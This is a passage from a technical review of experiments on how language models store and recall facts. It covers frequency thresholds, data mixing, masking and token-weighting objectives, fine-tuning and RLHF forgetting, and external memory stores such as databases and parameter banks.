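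The measured exponent agrees fairly well with the predicted value, but the agreement isn't decisive. In runs of equal length, a fact that occurs half as often gets half as many exposures, and larger networks often need fewer exposures to learn something. If the number of exposures needed were inversely proportional to the number of parameters, the exponent would be 1. The measured exponent is about halfway between 1 and the predicted value.

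Gu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in published models, using PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about real people, places and works. PopQA records the monthly views of each subject's Wikipedia page, which the researchers used as a stand-in for how often a fact occurs in training text. For each model, they estimated the popularity above which it answered at least 60% of questions correctly. In the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this threshold generally fell along a straight line when they plotted it against model size on logarithmic axes.

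The slope varied between families, and page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in text. A later comparison of 30 models, including Llama 3, found the same overall trend. Gu and colleagues used this trend to estimate that GPT-4 has 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. On PopQA, smaller models miss rarer facts. The theory predicts this, but so does any account in which larger models need fewer exposures to learn a fact.

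### Learning more from fewer facts

If frequency determines which facts a model stores, removing some facts from the training text should help it learn the others. Suppose biographies make up a fifth of the text. Removing half of the people while keeping that share fixed doubles how often each remaining person appears, which may lift them above the frequency threshold for learning.

Gu and colleagues tested this with a 410-million-parameter model, a mixing ratio of 0.2 and 1.28 million biographies. At 2 bits per parameter, the full set would take up only about 8% of the model's capacity. A model that saw a quarter of the biographies scored just under 25% on recall, so the scores appear to count everyone in the full set, including the people whose biographies the researchers removed. The exposures in this table are approximate.

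| Biographies kept | Exposures each | Recall over the full set | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 50 | 0.4% | 2.668 |
| 800,000 | 80 | 1.2% | 2.688 |
| 720,000 | 89 | 39.8% | 2.687 |
| 640,000 | 100 | 37.5% | 2.688 |
| 320,000 | 200 | 23.5% | 2.686 |

With 320,000 biographies, the model learned about 94% of them. Keeping 720,000 gave the best result, but with 800,000 the model recalled almost none.

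More exposures don't fully explain the improvement. Gu and colleagues also trained a model of the same size on all 1.28 million biographies for four times as long. Each biography again appeared about 200 times, but recall stayed near zero, compared with almost complete recall when the exposures were closer together. In the longer run, the model also processed four times as much web text and had four times as many biographies to learn.

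Loss on web text (last column) rose by about 0.02 although the amount of web text was the same, which suggests that the stored facts displaced something else. But the loss rose just as much with 800,000 biographies, when the model could recall hardly any of them. Either the model stored partial information that was not enough to produce the right answers, or something other than stored facts raised the loss.

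Gu and colleagues also tried raising the frequency by shortening the text. For this they used real biographies, taken from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each. They continued training a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on these and on the Pile, another large text collection, and tested whether it knew people's birth years and months. Keeping only half of the biographies quadrupled the number of facts the model learned.

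Their second method, compact knowledge mixing, kept all the paragraphs and added short records giving only a person's name, birth date and occupation. The total share of biographical text stayed at 10%. When the short records totaled 10% of the length of the original paragraphs, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact appeared three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many.

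The records raised the frequency of each fact, which is enough to explain the gain. The original paragraphs were still in the mixture, so the result doesn't show that removing fluent prose makes room for facts. Loss on the Pile was 2.286 without the records and 2.285 with the 30% mixture, so the extra facts didn't visibly displace anything. But birth years and months for 275,000 people come to only a few million bits, in a model that could hold about 820 million. Even if the model had been full, the effect on its loss might have been too small to notice.

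### Rare tasks in OLMo

Huang and colleagues found that long gaps between exposures made rare tasks harder for small regression networks to retain, even when the tasks appeared just as often overall. They repeated the experiment with OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens of general text.

The researchers added two artificial tasks to the text. Both used 100 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. In the comparison task, the tokens had a fixed order, and the model had to compare the positions of any two. In the modular addition task, it had to add two tokens as if they were numbers on a clock face. Each task had 10,000 examples, half of them held back for testing. The examples appeared at rates ranging from about 1,000 in every training batch to one in every ten batches.

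A model can find a structure in these tasks that lets it answer examples it has never encountered, so they are not facts in the usual sense. The comparison task comes closest to factual knowledge, since the order of the tokens is arbitrary and the model has to store it. Specifying an order of 100 tokens takes log₂(100!), or about 525 bits. Even the smallest OLMo model had plenty of room for that, but a model short of capacity could still fail to learn the task because it is rarely useful.

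Larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than smaller ones, and did well on held-back examples. Models learned more frequent tasks first, and this held for two arithmetic tasks that occurred naturally in the training text. Only the larger models learned to solve new modular addition examples, and only when the task was frequent enough.

For the spacing test, Huang and colleagues inserted one comparison example in every batch, or ten examples every ten batches, and so on up to 100 examples every 100 batches. The overall frequency was the same, but longer gaps led to a higher loss on the task. After each insertion, larger models retained more of what they had learned. This is good evidence that interference affects real language models, since limited storage alone would not explain why the gaps matter.

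Interference seems to depend on the amount of other text between two exposures to a fact, not simply on the number of updates. When Gu and colleagues doubled the batch size, the model made half as many updates between exposures but processed the same amount of web text. Recall barely changed, and smaller batches did slightly better at the two higher mixing ratios.

Huang and colleagues also measured interference inside the network. At a given point in training, they calculated which direction of change in the weights would most improve the comparison task, and in which direction training on ordinary text was changing the same weights. They compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They did this for the first-layer neurons most important to the task.

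In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity averaged less than 0.0001, with a spread of 0.02, so ordinary text hardly affected the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, and varied widely between batches. A positive average means that ordinary text pushed the weights in a helpful direction more often than not, so the evidence for interference is the variation rather than the average. The similarity of the whole update is consistent with this. When a batch contained examples of the task, the larger model's update pointed more reliably in the right direction, while chance overlaps with ordinary text dominated the smaller model's updates.

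Interference and limited storage are hard to treat as rival explanations because larger networks have less interference. Huang and colleagues mention concurrent work by Marek and colleagues, who found that models forget earlier tasks when they have little capacity left. But Allen-Zhu and Li's junk runs show that severe interference can occur before a network is full. A fact could therefore be missing from a small model for either reason, or both.

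Huang and colleagues didn't test larger models or models trained for an unusually long time, and they acknowledge that rarer or more frequent tasks might behave differently.

### Varying the language alone

None of these mixtures isolates the effect of training for fluency, because junk biographies add facts without making the language richer, and web text adds both facts and richer language. A direct test would hold the facts fixed and vary only the richness of the language around them, and two experiments come close to this.

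Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, built a miniature training text with separate streams for language and facts. The language stream consisted of three meaningless tokens, with the probability of each depending on the token before it. The factual stream consisted of 100 pairs of tokens in which the first always determined the second. Each of ten templates specified the probabilities for a sequence and the two positions where a fact would go. The researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in, then tested small networks on combinations of facts and templates from training and on new combinations. *Stats or Facts*, an abstract, describes a very similar model and reports that learning happened in stages.

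On familiar combinations, the networks eventually recalled every fact in every condition, but they generally took longer when each fact appeared in more templates. According to Behnia and colleagues, making either stream more complex delayed the learning of both.

Variety also helped, because networks often failed on new combinations when facts appeared in only one or two of the ten templates. In some designs, extra training didn't fix this. Depending on how the templates differed, the networks either gave the wrong fact or produced the wrong pattern of ordinary tokens.

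Behnia and colleagues took the layers that convert tokens to and from internal vectors out of a network trained on varied data and put them into a new one. The rest of the new network then learned to handle unfamiliar combinations, even from data with little variety. The architecture therefore had enough capacity for a good solution, but ordinary training on that data didn't find it. The experiment can't show what happens when a network's capacity is full, because storing 100 pairs takes less than 1,000 bits, while a standard network of that shape has about 50,000 parameters and could hold about 100,000 bits.

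In the other experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li replaced their sentence templates with biographies by Meta's LLaMA 2, which wrote 40 varied paragraphs about each person. The people and their attributes followed the same scheme as before. For a million people, this came to 22 gigabytes of text, about as much as Wikipedia. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, networks stored slightly less than with templates, and the reduction was greater for small networks.

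This result weakly supports the share claim. If varied prose took up most of a network's capacity, the loss should have been large, but it was small. Even this small loss may not be due to fluency. LLaMA 2 also invented irrelevant details about people, usually different ones each time, which Allen-Zhu and Li say used up capacity, and such details are closer to facts than to language. They suggest that smaller networks may also have had trouble with the variety of sentences. Biographies also cover a much narrower range of styles than the web.

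The missing control would use the same biographies, with the same frequency and spacing, in every run, plus filler text that contains no facts. The experimenter would vary only the number of idioms, collocations and formats in the filler, and repeat the runs on nearly full networks and on networks with spare capacity. If surface statistics take up capacity, the nearly full networks should store fewer biographies as the filler becomes more varied, even with longer training. If more varied language only interferes with learning, networks with spare capacity may also learn the biographies more slowly, but longer training should make up the difference.

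## Experiments that change what training rewards

The mixing experiments changed the training text. Researchers can instead keep the text the same and change which predictions count toward the loss. This is the most direct test of the rescue claim, that a network trained on another objective would keep facts it now loses. Several such changes raise scores on factual questions, but the network may already have had room for the extra facts, or it may only have become better at producing facts it had already stored.

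### Hiding names and dates

T5, a family of Google models from 2019, learns by filling gaps in text. Its usual objective, span corruption, removes 15% of the tokens at random and trains the model to supply them. Many of the gaps can be filled without factual knowledge. For example, anyone who knows English can complete "Lily couldn't ___ her eyes".

Salient span masking removes a name or a date instead, as in "President Franklin D. Roosevelt was born in ___". *REALM* (2020) introduced it to focus training on gaps that require world knowledge. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained the largest T5 models for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences with a missing name or date. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions from their weights alone, a task they call closed-book question answering. The table gives the percentage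 of answers that exactly matched an expected one, for versions of T5 that had learned only from unlabelled text before fine-tuning.

| Model | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 3 billion parameters | 29.5 | 32.4 | 45.1 |
| about 11 billion parameters | 32.8 | 35.6 | 52.5 |
| about 11 billion, with salient span masking | 35.2 | 42.8 | 61.6 |

Masking names and dates added between 2.4 and 9.1 percentage points. Going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters added between 3.2 and 7.4 points, although it also added about 16 billion bits of capacity, at 2 bits per parameter. *Studying Strategically* (2020), which proposes learning what to mask, made a similar comparison and suggested that the choice of mask could matter more than model size. In this table, the choice of mask mattered more on two of the three question sets.

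The gain came from the objective, not from the extra training or the choice of text. When Roberts and colleagues used ordinary span corruption on the same Wikipedia sentences, scores did not improve significantly. The rescue claim is therefore partly right, because a different objective can raise recall in the same network.

More practice on names and dates could explain this result even if no capacity was freed. In a sentence with two names or dates, salient span masking removes each one half the time, while span corruption removes any given token only 15% of the time, so the model gets about three times as much practice on each name per reading. The practice is also harder because salient span masking removes the whole name. Span corruption often leaves part of it visible, and a model can predict "Roosevelt" from "Franklin D." with little factual knowledge.

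The new task also resembles the test, since both require recalling a name or a date. T5 had probably already seen many of the facts, because its original training text includes many Wikipedia articles. Masking may have taught the model to produce stored names on demand. It may also have taught the model to word them as Wikipedia does, and wording affected the score. When Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers marked wrong, 20 were correct but worded differently from the expected answer. They did not check whether the model became worse at predicting ordinary text, as it should have if facts had displaced anything.

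In *REALM*, salient span masking also helped a system that looks up Wikipedia passages as it answers, and so doesn't need to store the facts. The system answered 38.2% of a set of Natural Questions correctly after training with salient spans, compared with 35.3% for random spans and 32.3% for random tokens. At least part of the benefit came from better searching, since before any fine-tuning the system found the answer among its top five passages 38.5% of the time with salient spans, compared with 26.1% for random spans and 24.2% for random tokens.

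Roberts and colleagues also removed the competing text by training T5 from scratch on only Wikipedia, for up to a trillion tokens, as many as the original models had processed. This model recalled far fewer facts than the originals, however long they trained it. It should have recalled more if web text had been crowding out Wikipedia's facts. They suspect that Wikipedia is too small and that the model overfitted, learning that text too closely to handle anything else. So the text that competes with facts for capacity may also help a network learn facts in a usable form.

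### Counting only the end of the sentence

When training a model that predicts every token in turn, a developer can leave some predictions out of the loss. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (2022) proposes counting only the second half of each sentence, because the opening words alone are rarely false. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the loss would exclude "Marie Curie was" and include "born in Warsaw". The rule is crude because "born in" still counts, but using grammar to choose the dividing point worked no better.

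The researchers continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, putting the article's title in front of each sentence, because a sentence about when "he" served in the Senate is useless if it's unclear who he is. They then had the model continue factual passages and compared the results with Wikipedia. In the table, "unsupported names" covers names, dates and similar items that don't appear in the relevant article, and "variety" is the proportion of four-word sequences that are distinct.

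| Further training | Unsupported names | Supported sentences | Variety | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia, ordinary loss | 52.5% | 2.8% | 0.85 | 0.2% |
| Wikipedia with titles | 34.4% | 4.2% | 0.84 | 0.3% |
| Wikipedia with titles, loss on second halves only | 31.6% | 7.6% | 0.81 | 1.4% |

Ordinary training on Wikipedia changed almost nothing. Most of the fall in unsupported names came from adding titles, and most of the rise in supported sentences came from the new loss.

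Fluency suffered slightly: repetition increased and variety fell, though random Wikipedia articles score only 0.77 for variety. The decline was clearer in a model with 530 billion parameters. Titles and the new loss together cut its unsupported names from 33.3% to 18.3%, but variety fell from 0.90 to 0.68.

The same apparent trade of style for facts occurs without any training. The figures in the table come from a model that picks at random among likely words. When the original 1.3-billion-parameter model instead always chose the most probable word, unsupported names fell to 39.9% and supported sentences rose to 12.9%, more than in any row of the table. Repetition rose to 33.1%. The weights were the same, so the model must already have held some facts that it failed to produce when it chose words at random. The new loss may work partly in the same way, by concentrating probability on fewer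 endings for each sentence.

### Choosing which tokens to learn from

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) dropped individual tokens from the loss. They first followed a 1.1-billion-parameter model through ordinary training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of tokens. It was low throughout on 51%, stayed high on 11% and rose on 12%.

Tokens that a model already predicts well have little influence on training. If the model gives the correct token probability *p*, the update to that token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. At 99% confidence, the update is close to zero, so easily predicted text hardly competes with facts. Tokens that stay hard to predict keep producing large updates. Lin and colleagues found that many of these tokens were noise and argue that training on them achieves little.

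Their method, selective language modeling, uses a reference model trained on a small, carefully chosen dataset to score each token:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Only the highest-scoring 60% or 70% of tokens in each batch count towards the loss. The 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 38.1% on nine mathematical and scientific tests, compared with 21.6% after ordinary training on the same pages. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 66.2%, compared with 55.8%. Most of these tests require working through problems. Scores on a broad multiple-choice test of science and mathematics, which depends more on knowledge, rose by only about 2 points for each model, and the smaller model still scored at chance level. Training this way on 80 billion tokens of general text improved results on 15 tests by 6.8% on average, with the largest gains in code and mathematics.

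Selective language modeling could reduce training on obscure facts, which it isn't designed to favour. Suppose that neither the model in training nor the reference model has learned Marie Curie's birthplace. Both have a loss of about 10 bits on "Warsaw", so the excess loss is near zero and the token doesn't count towards the training loss. The same happens with a typing error that neither model can predict. A routine step in a calculation, however, gets a high score if the reference model predicts it and the model in training doesn't.

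A more recent method needs no reference model. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, borrowed a measure that search engines use to find the words that distinguish one document from others. The weight of a token is proportional to

tf × (log((1 + N)/(1 + df)) + 1)

where tf is the number of times the token occurs in the passage, N is the number of recent passages, and df is the number of those that contain the token. The aim is to make words like "relativity" count for more than words like "the".

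The formula only loosely favours facts, because repeated words gain most and a passage often states a fact only once. With the settings in their main memorization experiments, N is 128, and the second factor is 1 for a token that occurs in every passage and about 5.2 for a token that occurs in only one. If "the" occurs ten times in a passage, each occurrence gets a relative weight of 10, about twice that of a birthplace mentioned once.

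Li and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 20,000 passages of general text, into which they had inserted 100 Wikipedia passages ten times each. In a 1.1-billion-parameter model with all its weights trainable, the longest run of tokens copied from an inserted passage averaged 3.5 tokens with the weighted loss and 8.3 with the ordinary one. Prediction of unseen text improved in five of the six setups and worsened in the other.

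If wording and facts compete for room, a model that memorises less wording might keep more facts, but the results don't show this. In one example, the ordinary model reproduced a sentence about an artillery company of 65 men moving to Little Rock in November 1860. The weighted model lost both the wording and the facts, and instead wrote a fluent sentence about an arsenal closing in 1917. On questions that came with a passage containing the answer, exact-match scores fell by less than 1.5 points in all six setups. Li and colleagues did not test closed-book recall. They also warn that giving common words less weight from the start of training might slow the learning of grammar.

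*Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) takes the opposite approach, giving more weight to examples that are already easy for the pretrained model so that fine-tuning does less damage to earlier abilities. Weighting whole passages worked much better than weighting individual tokens. The paper speculates that token weights leave a model with a high loss on words that were uncommon in pretraining. Those words would include the names of obscure people, so a loss that favours easy tokens would probably favour fluency over facts.

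### Style, topic and facts in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on specialised text changes what training rewards without changing the loss function, because the text has one subject and one style. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, measured how much of the resulting change in a model concerns facts. They fine-tuned three models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. They then had ChatGPT rewrite a thousand abstracts, changing one thing at a time. For example, one version of an abstract about a rare tumour used casual language, another kept the structure but discussed financial fraud, and a third replaced the medical facts with invented ones.

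The difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives to two versions shows which it favours. For style, the measure is

log [p(academic) / p(casual)] ≈ average log p(original) − average log p(casual version)

If this number rises during fine-tuning, the model has shifted towards academic style. Comparing the original abstracts with the versions containing invented facts measures factual learning in the same way.

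Shifts in topic and style explained most of the improvement on biomedical text, and facts explained only a small part. The shifts were strongest at the beginning of a text, and there the models learned them from the first 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. The models learned facts more slowly, and continued to learn them steadily as the number of abstracts grew. A higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, strengthened the shifts in topic and style but did not help the models learn more facts. These results fit the priority claim.

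Zhang and Wu also tested how much capacity each kind of learning needs, by limiting the number of parameters that fine-tuning could adjust in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes a matrix of weights W and learns a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has *d* rows and *d* columns, B is a *d* × *r* matrix and A is an *r* × *d* matrix, so the correction has only 2*dr* adjustable numbers. With a rank *r* of 1, these made up about 0.04% of the model's parameters, or some 2.8 million. Training only these numbers taught the model topic and style about as well as training all the parameters did. When there were many abstracts to learn from, however, the model learned facts much less well than it did with full training.

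Style seems to need almost no capacity by this measure, but pretraining had already included plenty of academic prose, so fine-tuning only had to make that style more likely. Picking one of a thousand learned styles takes about ten bits, no matter how many bits it took to learn them. Changing style therefore needn't displace many facts, but the styles a model has already learned could still take up a large share of its capacity.

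The fine-tuned models also became worse at predicting general web text. Again, shifts in topic and style explained most of the change, and loss of facts explained little. A model can seem to have forgotten a lot when fine-tuning has mainly changed the kind of text it predicts.

Mixing in Wikipedia text reduced these shifts only modestly. Zhang and Wu suggest leaving the first few tokens of each text out of the loss, much as the second-half loss leaves out the openings of sentences, but they did not test this. They also acknowledge that style and content can't always be separated, since technical terms belong to both.

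### Rewarding answers that people prefer

Developers of chatbots usually train them further after pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and a common formula turns the scores into a prediction:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

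The language model then generates answers, and training adjusts its weights to increase

average reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

The second term discourages the model from drifting too far from what it learned in pretraining, and β sets how strongly.

This objective does not directly reward truth. People who know that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw will prefer an answer that gets it right. If the question is about an obscure chemist, they may prefer whichever answer is clearer or more confident.

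Researchers call the resulting loss of other abilities the alignment tax. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reviews the evidence, including a 2024 finding by Yong Lin and colleagues that factual scores fell systematically as the reward gained influence over training. OpenAI said in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that RLHF did not improve exam results, and lowered them unless developers worked to prevent it. Ghosh and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of good responses, mostly changes the model's style and adds little knowledge.

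Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause of the alignment tax. One comparison provides at most one bit of information about which answer people prefer, so a million comparisons provide at most a million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fill 0.007% of a 7-billion-parameter model's capacity. This estimate excludes any information the reward model passes on from its own pretraining. Interference is a better explanation, since even updates that add little information can overwrite a fact. The model may also retain facts but become less likely to state them.

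Average scores can hide forgetting, because a model may lose some correct answers and gain others. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before later training and wrongly afterwards, and the reverse. Forgetting was low to moderate overall after instruction tuning, and after base models were trained with reinforcement learning or fine-tuned on example answers. Gains in mathematics and logic were moderate to large. Results were less clear when models that already followed instructions were trained much further. These findings suggest that the alignment tax exists but is usually limited.

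One proposed remedy is model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, for instance by averaging them. Harmon found that it does not reliably reduce forgetting. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) proposes orthogonal gradient projection instead. In its basic form, this technique identifies directions of change in the weights that would disturb earlier abilities, and removes them from each update *g*:

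g′ = g − Σᵢ (g · uᵢ) uᵢ

Here the uᵢ are the protected directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. The technique treats the tax as interference and relies on the network being able to learn the new behaviour in other directions.

Reinforcement learning can also improve recall. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, recall structured knowledge better than the base models they come from. The paper suggests that the alignment tax may not apply when a model has to search systematically through what it knows. If the reasoning models only got better at this search, the gain required no extra capacity to store facts.

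### Stored facts that a model fails to produce

Researchers need to know what a model had already stored to tell whether a new objective added facts or only made them easier to produce. Running Calderon and colleagues' original-passage test on T5 before and after salient span masking would help to show which of these the masking did.

Their results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro show how much storage and recall can differ. They compared facts from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their test with facts from the most-visited fifth. The model had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But without reasoning first, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

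Rarity therefore makes a fact harder to recall even after a model has stored it. Gu and colleagues looked for a threshold frequency in published models by counting correct answers on PopQA, so some of the rare facts that those models seemed to lack may have been stored but hard to recall.

GPT-5 also recalled fewer stored facts when a question reversed the order of the original text (74%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so a model can recognise an answer that it can't produce unaided.

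When reasoning models could reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find stored facts. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related knowledge needed to work it out. But these facts did not require several steps of inference, which makes the retrieval explanation more plausible.

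*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gave models the first token of the correct answer. In English tests, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on questions whose answers had more than one token. Random, incorrect and generic openings did not help. But the hint gives away part of the answer. If the first token is "War", a model that knows nothing about Marie Curie could still guess "Warsaw", because few other cities begin that way. The study therefore also tested whether models recognised the completed answers as correct, and they often did.

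Other researchers have found hidden facts without giving the model a hint. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that the correct answer was often among a model's most probable tokens even when it answered "unsure". *Inside-Out* ranked possible answers by scores computed from the internal states of three models. These scores revealed on average 40% more knowledge than scores based on the models' outputs.

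How much a model's recall can improve without storing new facts depends on the model's size. In Calderon and colleagues' tests of the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had stored but could not recall grew with size, peaking at 40% without reasoning and 33% with it. The smallest model lacked most of the facts, so a new training objective would help it mainly by getting it to store more of them. In the largest models, developers could raise factual scores considerably by rewarding recall of facts already in the weights.

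## Experiments that store facts outside the main weights

If facts and language compete for weights, storing the facts elsewhere should make a model of the same size better at modeling language. Testing this requires a network that can use an outside store during training. Ordinary retrieval can't test it because it adds documents to the prompt of a finished model, which has already learned facts in its weights.

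A network with an external store of facts could improve for two reasons. The store supplies facts that the network lacks, which would help even without competition for capacity. The network might also get better at other things because it no longer uses its weights to store facts, and only this effect is evidence of competition. Higher scores on factual questions don't distinguish the two effects, so the useful comparisons test the network on tasks that need few facts, or with the store switched off.

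Three teams have built networks that store facts outside the main weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues trained networks to query a database (*Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, 2025). Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple gave small networks a large bank of extra parameters, sorted by topic (*Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, 2025). Cheng, Tian and colleagues described Engram, a table of short word sequences developed at the Chinese company DeepSeek (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026). The three studies use different baselines, which affects what their results mean.

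| Study | Main network | Outside store | What the main baseline matches | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 124 million to 382 million parameters | 54.6 million facts | parameters and training text | the database and the extra tokens used for queries |
| Pouransari and colleagues | 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters | 4.6 billion to 21.1 billion parameters | parameters in use at one time | the rest of the bank |
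| Cheng and colleagues | 26.7 billion parameters including the table, 3.8 billion active per token | 5.7 billion parameters | total parameters, active parameters, training text and compute | only the table itself |

### Looking facts up in a database

When a network trained by Zhao and colleagues reaches "Napoleon was born on", it can write a query containing "Napoleon" and "Birth Date". A search program finds the closest entry in the database and inserts "August 15, 1769" into the text. The network then copies the date into the sentence.

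To teach this, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model insert queries and answers throughout about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The training loss excludes the inserted answers. It does include an answer, such as a date, when it appears again in the sentence, but by then the network only has to copy it. Salient span masking, by contrast, concentrates training on recalling names and dates.

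The baseline networks had the same design and were trained on the same articles without queries. The table shows the smallest and largest networks. "Supported statements" is the percentage of statements in generated biographies that Wikipedia supports, and "completions" is the percentage of factual sentences that the network finished correctly. The last column gives the average score on five tests of commonsense and elementary science, where guessing averages 30.7%.

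| Network | Supported statements | Completions | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, ordinary | 10.7% | 41.2% | 36.3% |
| 124 million, with database | 20.6% | 54.6% | 37.0% |
| 124 million, database switched off | 14.9% | 32.0% | not reported |
| 382 million, ordinary | 14.0% | 52.0% | 37.7% |
| 382 million, with database | 31.9% | 58.1% | 37.8% |
| 382 million, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% | not reported |

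The database clearly helps with facts. The 382-million-parameter network came close to the 34.0% that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored on biographies. But language understanding hardly improved, gaining between zero and 0.7 points across four networks. These tests might miss a small benefit, because even the best network scored only about 7 points above chance.

Zhao and colleagues also report that perplexity fell by an average of 1.98 points when the networks used the database and wrote their own queries. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The drop doesn't show that the networks became better at language, because perplexity would fall even if the only words that became easier to predict were the facts that the database supplied.

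The database was large enough for competition to be plausible. At 10 bits per fact, it holds 546 million bits, or about 70% of what the largest network could store at 2 bits per parameter. But the networks went through Wikipedia only eight times, so a fact stated once had eight exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks needed 100 exposures to reach even 1 bit per parameter. The ordinary networks had probably stored few of the rarer facts, so leaving those out of the loss probably freed little room.

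The networks with a database stored fewer facts in their weights, since they completed fewer sentences correctly than the baseline when the researchers switched the database off. They still completed over 30% correctly, though they may have guessed some of these. In a separate fine-tuning test on invented authors, leaving the answers out of the loss stopped the network from learning them but made no significant difference to its loss on the rest of the text. That dataset was too small to fill the network's capacity, so this isn't strong evidence against competition.

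Later work has the same ambiguity. *Co-LMLM* (2026) replaces written queries with vectors and reports lower perplexity and better factual precision than both the earlier design and ordinary models, with about the same language understanding. In *Search From the Start* (2026), a model that learns to search during pretraining answers more questions correctly than baselines that use equal compute, and it keeps its lead after both kinds of model are fine-tuned to search. Learning to search early therefore seems to help, but this could be because the model searches better, not because it has more room for language.

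### A bank of parameters sorted by topic

Pouransari and colleagues store facts in parameters instead of text. Before training, a program converts every document into a vector that reflects its subject, then sorts the documents into 16 clusters. It divides each cluster into 16 smaller ones and repeats this until the fourth level has 65,536 clusters. Each cluster can have its own block of parameters.

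To process a document, the program finds the closest cluster at each level and fetches the corresponding blocks. The network adds them to its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and uses them for the whole document. Training updates the main network and the fetched blocks but leaves the other blocks alone. If a block at level *l* has s_l parameters, then

fetched parameters = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄

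total in the bank = 16s₁ + 256s₂ + 4,096s₃ + 65,536s₄

The bank can therefore be very large while the network uses only a small part of it at a time. The 160-million-parameter network fetched 18 million parameters from a bank of 4.6 billion.

As a control, the researchers trained a "generic memory" that the network could use with any document and that was the same size as the fetched blocks. In the table, the common knowledge score averages results on tests such as reading comprehension and working out what a pronoun refers to, while the specific knowledge score includes trivia and science questions. The networks with memories were trained on 2.2 trillion tokens in total.

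| Main network | Memory | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | none, 1.1 trillion tokens | 45.9% | 34.1% | 17.2 |
| 160 million | generic | 47.9% | 35.7% | 16.7 |
| 160 million | fetched | 48.7% | 40.3% | 14.2 |
| 410 million | none, 2.2 trillion tokens | 53.2% | 41.1% | 13.8 |
| 410 million | generic | 55.5% | 41.8% | 13.8 |
| 410 million | fetched | 56.1% | 45.9% | 12.4 |
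| 1.4 billion | generic | 64.4% | 51.3% | 11.0 |
| 1.4 billion | fetched | 64.5% | 54.9% | 10.2 |

Fetched memories raised scores on specific knowledge by 3.6 to 4.6 points over generic memories, but raised scores on common knowledge by less than a point. The control matches only the number of parameters in use at one time. The smallest network and its memory bank together had nearly 30 times as many parameters as the network alone, so it is unsurprising that they held more facts.

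Most of the gain came without freeing any of the network's weights for other uses. The researchers froze the 160-million-parameter network, so its weights couldn't be reused, and trained only the memories. Specific knowledge still reached 39.2%, compared with 40.3% when they trained both.

The best test of competition here compares the 410-million-parameter network with a generic memory to the ordinary one, since neither can fetch facts from the bank. The first, which had trained with a bank, scored 2.3 points higher on common knowledge. Pouransari and colleagues say this preliminary result suggests that storing rare knowledge in the bank let the main network do better on common knowledge.

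The extra parameters or the training schedule could also explain the result. The generic memory added 50 million parameters, or 12%. The network with a bank also trained in two stages, first alone and then with the bank, while the ordinary one trained in a single run. At 160 million parameters, training in two stages instead of one raised the common-knowledge score by 1.3 points, with the same memories and the same amount of text. If rare knowledge had moved into the bank, the main network should have become worse at specific knowledge without the bank, but it scored slightly better than the ordinary network.

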